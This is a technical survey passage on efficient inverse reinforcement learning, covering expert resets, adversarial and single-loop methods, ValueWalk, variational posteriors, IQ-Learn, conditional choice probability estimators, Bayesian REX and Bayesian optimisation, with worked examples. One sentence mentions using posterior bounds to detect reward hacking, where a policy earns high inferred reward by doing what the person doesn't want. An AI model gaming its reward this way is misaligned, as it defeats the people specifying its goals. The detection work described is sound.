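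The demonstrations already show where a good policy goes, so Swamy and colleagues reset the learner to states that the expert visited. One of their algorithms starts with states from the last step of the demonstrations and learns what to do there, then moves back one step at a time to the start, keeping the later choices fixed. At each stage the learner only has to choose one action, so it never has to search the whole tree. The number of interactions then grows as T⁴|A|², multiplied by factors for the accuracy and the sizes of the policy and reward classes. For the 100-level tree, T⁴|A|² is 4 × 10⁸. A second algorithm learns a single policy for all steps by starting at a random point in a demonstration each time.

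Expert resets weaken the guarantee about accumulated mistakes. In classical IRL, the gap between the learner and the expert grows in proportion to the length of the task, but with expert resets it can grow with the square of the length. Suppose that in a 100-step task the learned policy has a 10% chance of a fatal mistake on the first step and is otherwise perfect. Training starts are spread along the whole demonstration, so only one in a hundred includes the first step, and the average error in training is only 0.001. In use, the policy always starts at the first step, so one time in ten it loses all 100 steps, an average loss of 10. A policy with this problem scores well from the expert's states and badly from the true starting point, so an evaluation has to include full runs from the beginning.

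Swamy and colleagues' practical method, FILTER, mixes the two kinds of start. Resetting half the time worked best for simulated walking and running, and resetting every time worked best in mazes, where exploration is harder. FILTER found strong policies with less interaction than a standard method in four of five environments. Swamy and colleagues could not prove that a policy trained on the mixture does well on both kinds of start, because a policy can do well on average but poorly on one of them.

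All this requires being able to put the learner into any state the expert visited. Most simulators allow this, but a physical robot can't be placed in mid-stride with the right momentum.

*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) removed this requirement by changing what the inner loop has to achieve. The expert need not be the best possible policy under the rewards that an adversarial outer loop picks, so a planner that looks for the optimum may send the learner far from anything the expert did. In one of the paper's examples, the outer loop responds by moving the reward to a neighbouring leaf of a tree, and the learner has to search the tree again, although the expert takes the same path every time. The paper proves that the learner only has to match the expert on average over the sequence of rewards.

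HyPE, the simpler of the two algorithms, trains the learner on equal amounts of its own experience and the expert's. The expert's steps show the learner where reward is, so it explores less, and HyPE needs no resets. The other algorithm, HyPER, also uses both kinds of experience to learn a model of the environment. It then resets the learner to the expert's states inside that model, where resets require only computation.

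Ren and colleagues tested the methods in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which artificial bodies learn to run and hop. They gave each method 64 demonstrations and sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one to make the task harder. HyPE and HyPER reached the expert's level with less interaction than the five alternatives, and the gap was larger in harder environments. HyPER used 150,000 steps, compared with a million for HyPE. In a large maze that a four-legged body has to cross, HyPE made some progress but did worse than behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions without planning. HyPER beat behavioural cloning, and it matched cloning's score with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE needed when given real resets.

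FILTER scored zero in Ren and colleagues' version of the maze, although Swamy and colleagues had reported record results there. According to Ren and colleagues, who include Swamy, the earlier experiments also trained on the expert's actions, which the paper didn't mention, so the record results can't be credited to resets alone.

The hybrid methods have weaker guarantees than resets. HyPE is provably efficient only under strong assumptions, including that its neural network can represent the result of every Bellman update. HyPER's bound multiplies errors in the learned model by the square of the task length, so a failure would show up as a policy that does well in the model but badly in the real environment. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also keeps the learner near the expert, but its inner loop does so by planning from recorded data and assigning low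 values to actions the data don't cover. The learner then gathers a limited amount of new experience to fill the gaps.

All of these methods have a more basic limitation for testing value hypotheses. Scoring a candidate reward with the Boltzmann formula requires Q-values for the behaviour that the reward implies, whereas these methods only find a policy that keeps up with the expert. The proofs guarantee a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under the true reward, but not a posterior over rewards or even a ranking of the ones tried along the way.

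### Changing the reward before planning has finished

PolicyWalk saves work by starting each planning run from the current policy. A more radical approach stops each run after a step or two and improves the policy and the reward together.

Adversarial methods popularized alternating short policy updates with reward updates. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, a classifier called the discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the learner's. The learner's reward is high when the discriminator classifies its actions as the expert's. The learner updates its policy for a few steps to increase this reward, then the discriminator is trained again, and the cycle repeats. If the process converges exactly, it reaches the same solution as maximum-entropy IRL.

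Training often doesn't settle, because the discriminator captures only how the current learner differs from the expert. The target changes as the learner does, and the learner's score can rise and fall throughout. If the discriminator becomes too good, it rejects everything the learner does, and its scores no longer help the learner improve. The final discriminator is also a poor record of what the expert wants, because if the learner imitates the expert perfectly, the discriminator can't tell them apart.

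Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, showed that alternating updates can be made to converge. Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Improve the policy once, by making each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value.
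3. Take one trajectory from the expert and one from the new policy.
4. Adjust the reward's parameters to raise the total for the expert's trajectory and lower it for the learner's.

If the policy in step 3 were optimal for the current reward, the adjustment in step 4 would follow the exact gradient of the likelihood, apart from sampling noise. It isn't optimal, and that is where instability can come from. Zeng and colleagues control the error by making the reward move slowly. Let eₖ be the largest gap in round k between the current policy's Q-values and the optimal ones. They prove that

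eₖ ≤ γ eₖ₋₁ + 2L · (size of the last reward change)

where L measures how strongly the optimal Q-values respond to the reward's parameters. Each round shrinks the old gap by a factor of γ and adds a new one. If the reward changes by the same small amount every time, the gap settles at no more than 2L/(1 − γ) times that amount. Moving from a discount factor of 0.95 to 0.99 makes this limit five times as large even if L stays the same, so long-horizon problems need slower reward updates. With suitable step sizes, the average policy error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many.

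The algorithm is only certain to reach a point where small changes to the reward no longer improve the fit. That point is the best possible fit if the reward is linear, but it may be a local optimum if the reward is a neural network. Runs with different starting values may then end with different rewards, so it is worth making several, though each one adds computation.

Zeng and colleagues tested versions of their method on five MuJoCo tasks, using a single expert demonstration per task. On each task, one of these versions scored highest, though often by a small margin. On the hopper task, it scored 3,122, compared with 3,075 for the next-best method and 3,593 for the expert. In a harder test, they inferred a reward from a simulated four-legged ant and used it to train an ant with disabled legs. The ant trained on their reward scored 188, compared with 156 for the next-best method and 130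 for AIRL, an adversarial method designed to recover reusable rewards. Training on the true reward gave a score of 320, so the best inferred reward achieved less than 60% of that score.

#### Finding a reward to fit the policy

Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a neat way to stop planning early and still have an optimal policy. Classical IRL fixes a reward and searches for its best policy. Their method, TRIRL, makes a limited search for a better policy and then calculates a reward for which that policy is optimal. It starts with a reward r and its optimal policy, and proceeds as follows:

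1. Run the policy, and train a classifier to estimate D, the logarithm of how many times more often the expert takes each action in each state than the learner does.
2. Propose a new reward, (1 − ε)r + εβD, where ε sets the size of the change and β the scale.
3. Find the best policy for the proposed reward among those close to the current policy. This neighbourhood is the trust region.
4. Replace ε in the proposed reward with ε/(1 + η), where η measures how strongly the trust region held the policy back.

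If the limit has no effect, η is 0 and the proposed reward does not change. With ε = 0.4 and η = 3, the reward moves only a quarter as far, as if ε had been 0.1.

The proof uses policy invariance, the fact that potential shaping doesn't affect behaviour. Holding the new policy near the old one with strength η has the same effect as adding η times the logarithm of the old policy's probabilities to the reward. Under the maximum-entropy model, that logarithm equals Q(s, a) − V(s), which is the old reward plus potential shaping. The trust region therefore mixes some of the old reward into the new one, and the policy from step 3 is exactly optimal for the mixture without further planning. Diwan and colleagues show that repeating these steps brings the learner steadily closer to the expert, as classical IRL does.

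That holds if the classifier and the limited search are both exact, but neural networks only approximate them. The best-performing version also departs from the theory by enforcing the trust region separately in every state. Across eight simulated tasks with 20 runs each, it averaged 0.79 on a scale where the expert scores 1, compared with 0.63 for a version closer to the theory and 0.33 for GAIL.

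Diwan and colleagues also deleted the learned policy and trained a new one from scratch on the learned reward. This is a good test of whether a method has found a reward at all, or only a signal that happened to guide one learner. The scores use the same scale:

| Task | TRIRL, original training | TRIRL, retrained | AIRL, original training | AIRL, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
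| Ant | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

AIRL's rewards mostly stopped working without the learner that had been trained alongside them. TRIRL's rewards worked much better, but outside the maze, scores still fell 16% to 31% below the original. TRIRL's rewards were also sensitive to some changes in the environment. When Diwan and colleagues lowered gravity to that of Mars, the half-cheetah scored only 0.30.

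TRIRL saves computation only in comparison with IRL that runs complete inner loops. On the ant task, it took 71 to 82 seconds per million steps, depending on how many past classifiers it kept, compared with 51 for GAIL. Across all tasks, it used nearly seven times as much memory as GAIL. The experiments didn't include classical IRL with complete inner loops, so they don't measure how much planning TRIRL saves. Training may also fail to converge if the trust region is too large, or take prohibitively long if it is too small.

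#### Making each reward update count

Another strategy keeps the inner loop and aims for a more accurate update after each run. In *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026) calculate how a small change in the reward would change the optimal policy, and how that would change the fit to the demonstrations. The result is called a hypergradient. Calculating it normally requires the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix with one row and one column for every policy parameter. For a policy with 100,000 parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁰ entries and takes up about 40 gigabytes.

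Sevriukov and colleagues prove that, at the optimum of the inner loop, the Hessian is proportional to the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the policy's action probabilities are to its parameters. A program can estimate this matrix from sampled trajectories and store only a compressed sketch of it. A sketch with 100 rows would need about 40 megabytes for the same policy.

The proof assumes that the inner loop has run to completion and that the policy class contains the exact optimum. If planning stops early, the two matrices no longer match and the update may point in the wrong direction. When the assumptions hold, the hypergradient and the simple difference between trajectories that Zeng and colleagues use are gradients of the same likelihood, so they must agree up to a constant, and the simple difference needs no matrix. The hypergradient can therefore have an advantage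 only when the policy is not quite optimal, and its formula is only an approximation in those cases.

The evidence so far is limited to small problems. Sevriukov and colleagues compared their method with the single-loop algorithm under matched computational budgets on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and a linear control problem. They report that the policies were competitive and that the learned reward ranked behaviour well. The sketch used less memory than storing the full matrix, and sometimes took less time.

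## Scoring candidate rewards without planning

The Boltzmann formula needs Q-values, but they don't have to come from planning. A program can propose the Q-values first and then calculate which reward would produce them. It can also estimate people's choice probabilities directly from data, or skip the Boltzmann formula and score rewards by how well they match people's rankings of trajectories. These shortcuts need other inputs, such as a transition model, a large dataset or extra human judgements.

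### From Q-values to rewards

Planning takes many sweeps because Q-values appear on both sides of the Bellman equation. Rearranging the equation puts the reward on its own:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, b)

Once a program has proposed a full table of Q-values, it has every term on the right-hand side and can compute the reward in one pass through the table. When γ is below 1, each reward table corresponds to exactly one table of optimal Q-values and vice versa, so a search over Q-values can reach every possible reward.

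Consider a person who is either at home or in the park, and who at each step can stay or walk to the other place. With γ = 0.9, a program proposes the Q-values in the first column:

| State and action | Proposed Q-value | Best Q-value in the next state | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, stay | 8.1 | 9 | 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 |
| Home, walk to the park | 9 | 10 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |
| Park, stay | 10 | 10 | 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 |
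| Park, walk home | 8.1 | 9 | 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 |

Four subtractions show that this person gets a reward of 1 for each step spent staying in the park and nothing otherwise. Computing Q-values from those rewards by value iteration, starting from zero, takes 44 sweeps to bring the Q-value of staying in the park within 1% of its correct value, 10.

Changing one Q-value changes several rewards. If the proposed Q-value for walking to the park rises from 9 to 9.5, the reward for that action rises to 0.5. The rewards for staying at home and for walking home both fall to −0.45, because being at home is now worth more while the Q-values of those two actions haven't changed. An arbitrary table of Q-values therefore tends to imply an odd-looking reward, which only the prior over rewards can rule out.

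This makes the approach poorly suited to small reward classes. A problem with 144 states and four actions has 576 Q-values, but a linear reward with five weights can produce only a five-dimensional subset of the possible tables, so almost every proposal would imply a reward outside the class. The approach works best when the reward has as many free parameters as the table being searched has entries. If the reward depends only on the state, for example, the program can propose one value per state instead of one per state-action pair.

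### ValueWalk

Bajgar and colleagues built a sampler called ValueWalk on this calculation. It scores a proposal as follows:

1. Propose a Q-value for every state and action.
2. Calculate the rewards they imply.
3. Find the prior probability of those rewards, and multiply it by a determinant that corrects for searching over Q-values when the prior is about rewards.
4. Multiply by the Boltzmann likelihood of the demonstrations, which follows directly from the proposed Q-values.

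The sampler then accepts or rejects the proposal much as PolicyWalk does. It needs to recalculate the determinant only when the best policy changes, and Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving the determinant out made little difference to the samples.

All these steps are easy to differentiate if a smooth approximation replaces the maximum. ValueWalk can therefore use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that follows the slope of the posterior to make long moves that are still likely to be accepted. PolicyWalk takes small random steps, so successive samples are similar and each adds less information. To account for this, Bajgar and colleagues measured the time per effective sample, which is the time needed to gain as much information as one independent sample gives. They also ran PolicyWalk with the Hamiltonian sampler. The table gives seconds per effective sample in grid worlds with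 known transition probabilities.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian sampler | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk is 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. The better sampler accounts for a factor of 13, and avoiding planning by switching to Q-values accounts for a further factor of 24. At these speeds, a thousand effective samples would take PolicyWalk nearly three days, PolicyWalk with the better sampler about five hours, and ValueWalk 13 minutes.

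The faster method doesn't appear to be less accurate. On the 9-state grid, where the expert heads for a goal worth 10 and avoids a square worth −30, statistical tests found no significant difference between the two methods' posteriors. Neither method could determine whether the goal is good at all, because an expert who keeps heading for a square where the task ends may like that square or may only want to escape worse ones.

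ValueWalk avoids planning but relies on the transition probabilities. If they are unknown, the sampler can infer them along with the Q-values, or it can use only recorded transitions and assume that each action could only have led to the state that followed it. The second option is crude when outcomes are random, and it provides no information about unrecorded actions.

Bajgar and colleagues used recorded transitions for three control tasks with continuous states: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a simulated spacecraft. They represented the Q-values with a small neural network and sampled its weights. Even without an inner loop, drawing thousands of samples took between 2 and 19 hours per run, with the larger runs on a GPU.

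### Faster approximations to the posterior

Variational inference is much faster than sampling. It starts with a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and adjusts their parameters until they match the posterior as closely as possible. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it to build AVRIL, which trains two neural networks together. One gives a mean and a variance for each reward, and the other gives Q-values. Training rewards the networks for

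- assigning high Boltzmann probabilities to the demonstrated actions,
- keeping the distribution over rewards close to the prior, and
- making the two networks agree, so that the reward Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) implied by each recorded step is likely under the first network's distribution.

Here s′ and a′ are the expert's next state and action, so AVRIL needs only recorded demonstrations. On the three control tasks, it finished in one to five minutes.

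Working from records alone matters in medicine, where researchers can't test a half-trained policy on patients. Chan and van der Schaar applied AVRIL to daily intensive care records to predict whether doctors would ventilate a patient and whether they would give antibiotics. AVRIL predicted held-out decisions more accurately than the other methods in the comparison. The inferred reward for ventilating an otherwise average patient rose sharply as blood oxygen fell below normal, as one would expect. Since nobody knows the doctors' true reward, these results can't show whether AVRIL's uncertainty estimates for it are accurate.

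AVRIL does badly in grid worlds. On Bajgar and colleagues' 9-state grid, its posterior was so narrow that the true rewards of both the goal and the dangerous square were extremely unlikely under it. This happened because AVRIL's second network holds a single estimate of the Q-values. Many different sets of Q-values may fit the demonstrations, but AVRIL ties the reward to one of them and so misses most of the uncertainty. It also gave the dangerous square about the same reward as most others, because the expert never went there and AVRIL had no transition model to show what the expert had avoided. A version with a transition model fixed this second problem.

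The weight on the agreement term is also hard to set. If it's too low, the posterior falls back to the prior, and if it's too high, the posterior shrinks towards a single point.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (QVIRL) addresses the narrowness by learning a distribution over Q-values, with a mean and variance for each Q-value and a measure of how strongly different Q-values vary together. The inverse Bellman step then gives the distribution over rewards. The maximum of several normally distributed numbers isn't normally distributed, so QVIRL approximates it with a formula from 1961.

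In 100 random 64-state grid worlds, the 90% intervals contained the true reward 89% of the time for ValueWalk, 90% for QVIRL and 52% for AVRIL. AVRIL was therefore overconfident, even though its agreement weight had been tuned for the test. On a scale where acting at random scores 0 and the best policy scores 100, policies based on the average inferred reward scored 75 for ValueWalk, 71 for QVIRL and −22 for AVRIL.

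QVIRL also works on problems far too large for ValueWalk. It learned two Atari games from raw pixels and 20 demonstrations each, scoring 19.7 in Pong, where the maximum is 21, and 701 in Space Invaders. The evidence that its intervals are accurate comes only from the small grid worlds, because no reference sampler can handle Atari. Its uncertainty is trained only where it has data, so it works best with extra recordings of non-expert behaviour that show what happens in places the expert avoids.

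### IQ-Learn

If a single best reward is enough, the inverse Bellman step leads to an even simpler method. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, start from the softened Bellman equation, in which the reward is

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ln Σ exp(Q(s′, b))

Under this model, the best policy for any set of Q-values is the Boltzmann policy, so one network can represent both the reward and the behaviour. Training raises the implied reward of the expert's steps and lowers the softened value of the starting states, which is the most any policy could achieve under the implied reward, counting a bonus for randomness. As in maximum-entropy IRL, this searches for a reward under which the expert does as well as possible compared with the best alternative, but there is no separate policy to train.

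Garg and colleagues prove that with a full table of Q-values this objective has a single best solution, so it avoids GAIL's unstable training of two networks against each other. Implementing IQ-Learn adds fewer than 15 lines of code to a standard algorithm. It needs only recorded transitions, although it can also use new experience. It is a strong imitator, scoring 20.0 in Pong and 740 in Space Invaders in the QVIRL experiments, slightly above QVIRL in both.

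The rewards IQ-Learn infers are less trustworthy than the behaviour it learns. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Enoch Kang and colleagues that methods of this kind, including GAIL, constrain the Q-values only in the situations the expert visited. Elsewhere, the Q-values and the rewards calculated from them could be almost anything. A driver who never crashes provides no data on crashing, so the inferred rewards may imply that a crash is harmless. This hardly affects the imitation of careful driving, but it could badly mislead anyone who wants to know what the driver values. IQ-Learn gives one number for the crash reward, whereas a Bayesian method would at least give a wide range, which would show how uncertain the reward is.

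Garg and colleagues found a high correlation between learned and true rewards on standard benchmarks. This is encouraging, but the overall correlation can be high even when the learned rewards for a few rare and important states are badly wrong.

### Estimating choices before rewards

Economists had found a different way to avoid planning in 1993. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller used the fact that choice probabilities already contain information about Q-values. Dividing one Boltzmann probability by another cancels the denominator, which gives

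Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = (1/α) · ln( P(a | s) / P(b | s) )

The driver at the fork took the scenic road on two mornings out of three. With α = 2, the scenic road's Q-value is therefore about ln(2)/2 = 0.35 higher than the short road's. The scenery reward implies a gap of 0.9 and the hurry reward a gap of −0.81, so the scenery reward is closer. (Three mornings is too few for a reliable estimate, of course.)

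This inversion gives only the differences between actions in the same state. To estimate a reward from them, economists usually assume that it is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes of driving and miles of scenery. Rawat and Rust describe the resulting conditional choice probability estimator, which works as follows with α set to 1:

1. Estimate from the data how often people choose each action in each state, and how likely each next state is.
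2. For every state and action, calculate the expected discounted total of each feature if the person takes that action and afterwards behaves like the people in the data.
3. Calculate a similar total for the hidden influences on people's choices.
4. For each candidate set of weights, multiply the feature totals by the weights and add the total from step 3. The results serve as the Q-values in the Boltzmann formula.

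Step 3 is needed because people who choose an unusual action probably had an unusual reason for it. Under the economists' assumptions, the average hidden benefit of a chosen action is −ln P(a | s). This is 0.69 for an action that people choose half the time and 4.6 for one they choose 1% of the time.

Only steps 2 and 3 involve looking ahead, and they evaluate the observed behaviour instead of searching for the best behaviour. With K features, they require solving K + 1 systems of linear equations once. In the 144-state grid world with four features, that takes about 15 million operations, compared with 11 million for value iteration on a single candidate. Scoring each further candidate takes only a few multiplications per observed choice.

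The scores differ somewhat from those planning would give. Step 2 assumes that the person will keep behaving as in the data, which is right for the true reward but not for the others, so a wrong candidate's Q-values combine its own rewards with behaviour that suits a different reward. Given enough data, the true weights still fit best, but the scores of candidates far from the truth can be misleading. The estimator is therefore better for finding the best candidate than for computing a posterior over all of them.

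The method also needs plenty of data. If nobody in the sample took an action in some state, its estimated probability is zero and the logarithm is infinite, so the first step has to smooth the estimates. Errors in the first step also make the estimated weights less precise than those from Rust's nested fixed point algorithm. To address this, Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira proposed in 2002 using the estimated reward to update the choice probabilities, estimating the reward again, and repeating. If the process converges, it reaches the same answer as maximising the likelihood with full planning, but with fewer planning steps.

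#### Joining the estimator to machine learning

The original estimator lists every state, which is impossible with many variables or with images. Rawat and Rust describe several recent methods that combine its logic with machine learning. Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt estimate the totals in steps 2 and 3 directly from recorded transitions, using temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each estimate towards the one for the next state. This removes the need for a transition model, and a final correction makes the weights less sensitive to first-stage errors. However, if a simple transition model is correct, an estimator that uses it will be more precise. Oğuz and Bray rewrite the Bellman equation to remove the inner loop, and they report speedups of up to a thousandfold.

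Kang and colleagues' method, GLADIUS, addresses a problem in learning from recorded transitions when outcomes are random. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10 with equal probability. The expected value is 5, but each recorded outcome differs from it by 5, so the squared error averages 25 before discounting even when every Q-value is correct. Training can reduce this error by making the two states' estimated values closer than they should be. GLADIUS trains a second network to predict the expected next value and uses it to subtract the part of the error that comes from chance. It also requires an anchor action, one whose reward is known in every state. Together with the inversion formula, this assumption determines the Q-values that IQ-Learn leaves undetermined, provided the data and the networks are good enough.

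van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, start with the reward that always fits perfectly, the logarithm of each action's probability. Although it is a poor guide to a changed environment, they prove that it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. The reason is that potential shaping raises or lowers the value of every policy by the same amount. An analyst could therefore estimate how much doctors would lose, by their own lights, if a hospital removed one treatment from the menu, without ever determining their true reward.

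If the analyst does want the reward, an anchor action makes it possible to calculate it. Suppose the anchor's reward is zero everywhere. Let q(s, a) be the value of taking action a and then always choosing the anchor, with ln P(a | s) as the reward. Then

R(s, a) = q(s, a) − q(s, anchor)

This means evaluating one fixed policy, without searching over rewards or policies. Van der Laan and colleagues allow a more general assumption, that the average reward under some reference policy is known in each state. They also derive confidence intervals that, under certain conditions, remain valid when flexible machine-learning models estimate the choice probabilities.

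All of this depends on the anchor. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption about it still produces a reward that fits the observed behaviour perfectly, so the mistake can't be detected from the data. It may only become apparent when predictions fail in new circumstances.

### Learning from ranked trajectories

Inferring a reward from rankings doesn't require Q-values, because scoring a reward against a comparison under the Bradley–Terry model only requires adding up the reward along two given trajectories. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) used this in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* to compute a posterior over rewards for Atari games, with a method called Bayesian REX. Its likelihood is the product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities of all the ranked pairs, with each trajectory's total reward first multiplied by β, a number that measures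 how reliable the rankings are. The method needs rankings, but no transition model, simulator or new experience while it infers the reward. The rankings can come from a person, or from a recording of a learner that improves over time, with later attempts ranked above earlier ones. A program can also add random actions to a demonstration and rank the noisier versions lower.

A neural network reward would still make sampling slow, because every change to the network would require running it again on every frame of every trajectory. Brown and colleagues avoid this in two steps. They first train a network on the demonstrations with self-supervised tasks, for which the recordings themselves provide the right answers, so that it learns to summarise each frame as a short list of features φ(s). Then they freeze everything except the last layer, which makes the reward linear:

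R(s) = w · φ(s)

The total reward of a trajectory is now w · Φ, where Φ is the sum of its features over all frames. A program calculates Φ once for each trajectory, and scoring a new candidate w then takes only one dot product per trajectory. On a personal laptop, Bayesian REX drew 100,000 samples in five minutes, or about 3 milliseconds each. If each sample required an hour of reinforcement learning, the same number would take more than 11 years.

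Using the inferred rewards, Bayesian REX learned to play Atari games without seeing the score, and it did as well as or better than leading methods that infer only a single reward. Because the rankings show which behavior is better, the learner can also surpass the best demonstration, which is difficult for a method that assumes the expert is nearly optimal.

Assessing a given policy with the samples also takes little compute. A program runs the policy, adds up its features and multiplies them by each of the 100,000 sampled weights to estimate the policy's total reward under each. If the model is right, the true total has a 95% chance of being above the 5th percentile of these estimates. Brown and colleagues used such bounds to rank policies by risk and to detect reward hacking, where a policy earns a high inferred reward by doing something the person doesn't want.

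These bounds assume that the frozen features capture what matters to the person. If the features omit something important, no choice of weights can recover it, and the posterior may still be narrow. Rankings also give no information about anything the trajectories have in common. If every recorded drive includes the same stretch of motorway, ranking the drives will not show whether the driver likes motorways. A demonstration in a known environment can reveal more, because the driver also chose against the other available roads, but extracting that information requires planning or one of its substitutes.

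### Turning the reward into behaviour

A method that infers Q-values already has a policy for the environment that produced the data. ValueWalk chooses the action with the highest median Q-value across its samples, which takes less than a millisecond per decision. IQ-Learn's network can be used in the same way. But the Q-values depend on the old transitions, so if a new road opens, a program has to plan again with the reward. Rawat and Rust conclude that predicting behaviour under changed transitions still requires a model of the environment, even when the reward was inferred without one. The hospital example also needs planning, because predicting what doctors would choose from the shorter menu means solving the softened Bellman equation for that menu.

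Bayesian REX has no Q-values, so it always needs reinforcement learning to produce a policy. This can take hours or days for games played from images, but training once at the end takes far less computation than training once for each candidate reward.

That saving disappears if a later step needs the best policy for every sampled reward. In experiments in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner chose where to ask for its next demonstration based on uncertainty about Q-values. AVRIL doesn't provide this uncertainty, so the experimenters had to draw rewards from its posterior and run value iteration on each one to include it in the comparison. This was feasible in a small grid world, but the paper describes it as very computationally demanding and unworkable in larger environments or where the transitions are unknown.

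## Testing fewer candidates with Bayesian optimisation

If every test needs a full planning run, a researcher can still save computation by running fewer tests. Bayesian optimisation uses the scores of the candidates tested so far to predict the scores of untested ones, then tests whichever looks most promising. The score is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations, so lower is better. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) recommends the method for functions that take minutes or hours to evaluate, which is about how long deep reinforcement learning takes to test a reward.

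### Predicting scores and picking the next test

The predictions usually come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each untested candidate a bell curve of possible scores. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the scores of two candidates are correlated. The most common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(θ, θ′) = exp(−‖θ − θ′‖² / 2ℓ²)

where θ is the list of a reward's parameters. The lengthscale ℓ sets how far apart two candidates can be before the score of one is no guide to the score of the other. Given the scores y of the tested candidates, the bell curve for a new candidate has

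mean = m + kᵀK⁻¹(y − m)

variance = v(1 − kᵀK⁻¹k)

Here K holds the correlations among the tested candidates, k holds their correlations with the new one, and m and v are the mean and variance assumed before any tests. (If repeated tests of one candidate give different scores, as in deep reinforcement learning, K gets an extra noise term on its diagonal.)

The usual rule for choosing the next test is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best score so far, counting zero if it doesn't beat it. With s for the standard deviation of the bell curve,

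EI = s · [zΦ(z) + φ(z)], where z = (best score − mean) / s

and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal curve.

Suppose each scenic stretch costs our driver w, so that w = 1 is the hurry reward and w = 0 the scenery reward. On the three mornings of data, these two candidates score 3.78 and 2.26. Let m = 3, v = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, and consider w = 0.25. Its correlation is 0.882 with w = 0 and 0.325 with w = 1, and the correlation between those two is 0.135. Solving the equations gives weights of 0.854 and 0.209, so the predicted score is

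3 + 0.854 × (2.26 − 3) + 0.209 × (3.78 − 3) = 2.53

The variance is 1 − (0.882 × 0.854 + 0.325 × 0.209) = 0.18, so s = 0.42 and z = −0.64. The expected improvement is about 0.07. The same calculation for two other candidates gives:

| w | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.53 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 3.51 | 0.42 | 0.0002 |

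The score is most uncertain at the midpoint, but not uncertain enough to outweigh the poor score predicted there. Between 0 and 1, expected improvement is highest near w = 0.25, so that is the next candidate to test. Planning with w = 0.25 gives an actual score of 1.93, close to the best possible score of 1.91 at w = 0.32. Choosing this candidate required no planning, so a program can compare thousands of candidates this way before testing one.

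### Why standard kernels fail on rewards

In *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) first tried this approach with standard kernels and got poor results because of policy invariance. In their 6-by-6 gridworld, an agent collects coins, and the reward is an S-shaped function of the number of coins in a square plus a constant. Two rewards whose constants differ by 2 imply the same behaviour and get the same score, but with ℓ = 0.5 the RBF kernel gives them a correlation of only exp(−8), or 0.0003. Testing one therefore barely reduces the model's uncertainty about the other, and the search may use another planning run to compute the same score.

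A longer lengthscale would blur differences that do affect behaviour. Here one could drop the constant, but other equivalences involve several parameters at once and are harder to spot.

The solution in BO-IRL, Balakrishnan and colleagues' method, is to measure the distance between rewards by how they rank trajectories. For a demonstrated trajectory τ, the program generates some random trajectories τ′ with the same starting state and the same length. Dividing the maximum-entropy probability of τ by the total for τ and the random trajectories cancels Z, the sum over all routes that makes planning necessary:

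ρ(θ) = exp(R_θ(τ)) / (exp(R_θ(τ)) + Σ exp(R_θ(τ′)))

With a single random trajectory, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. It needs no planning, however many trajectories there are.

Adding a constant c to the reward in every state raises the total of every trajectory of length L by c(1 + γ + … + γᴸ⁻¹). This multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so ρ stays the same. At the fork, suppose the driver demonstrated the scenic road and the random trajectory took the short one. Both visit four states, with the short drive spending two steps at the office. Under the hurry reward, their totals are −1.71 and −0.9, so

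ρ = exp(−1.71) / (exp(−1.71) + exp(−0.9)) = 0.181 / (0.181 + 0.407) = 0.308

Adding 2 everywhere raises both totals by 2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 6.878, to 5.168 and 5.978. Now

ρ = 175.6 / (175.6 + 394.6) = 0.308

The two drives must be the same length. If each ended on reaching the office, the constant would be added for one extra step of the scenic drive, and ρ would rise to 0.692.

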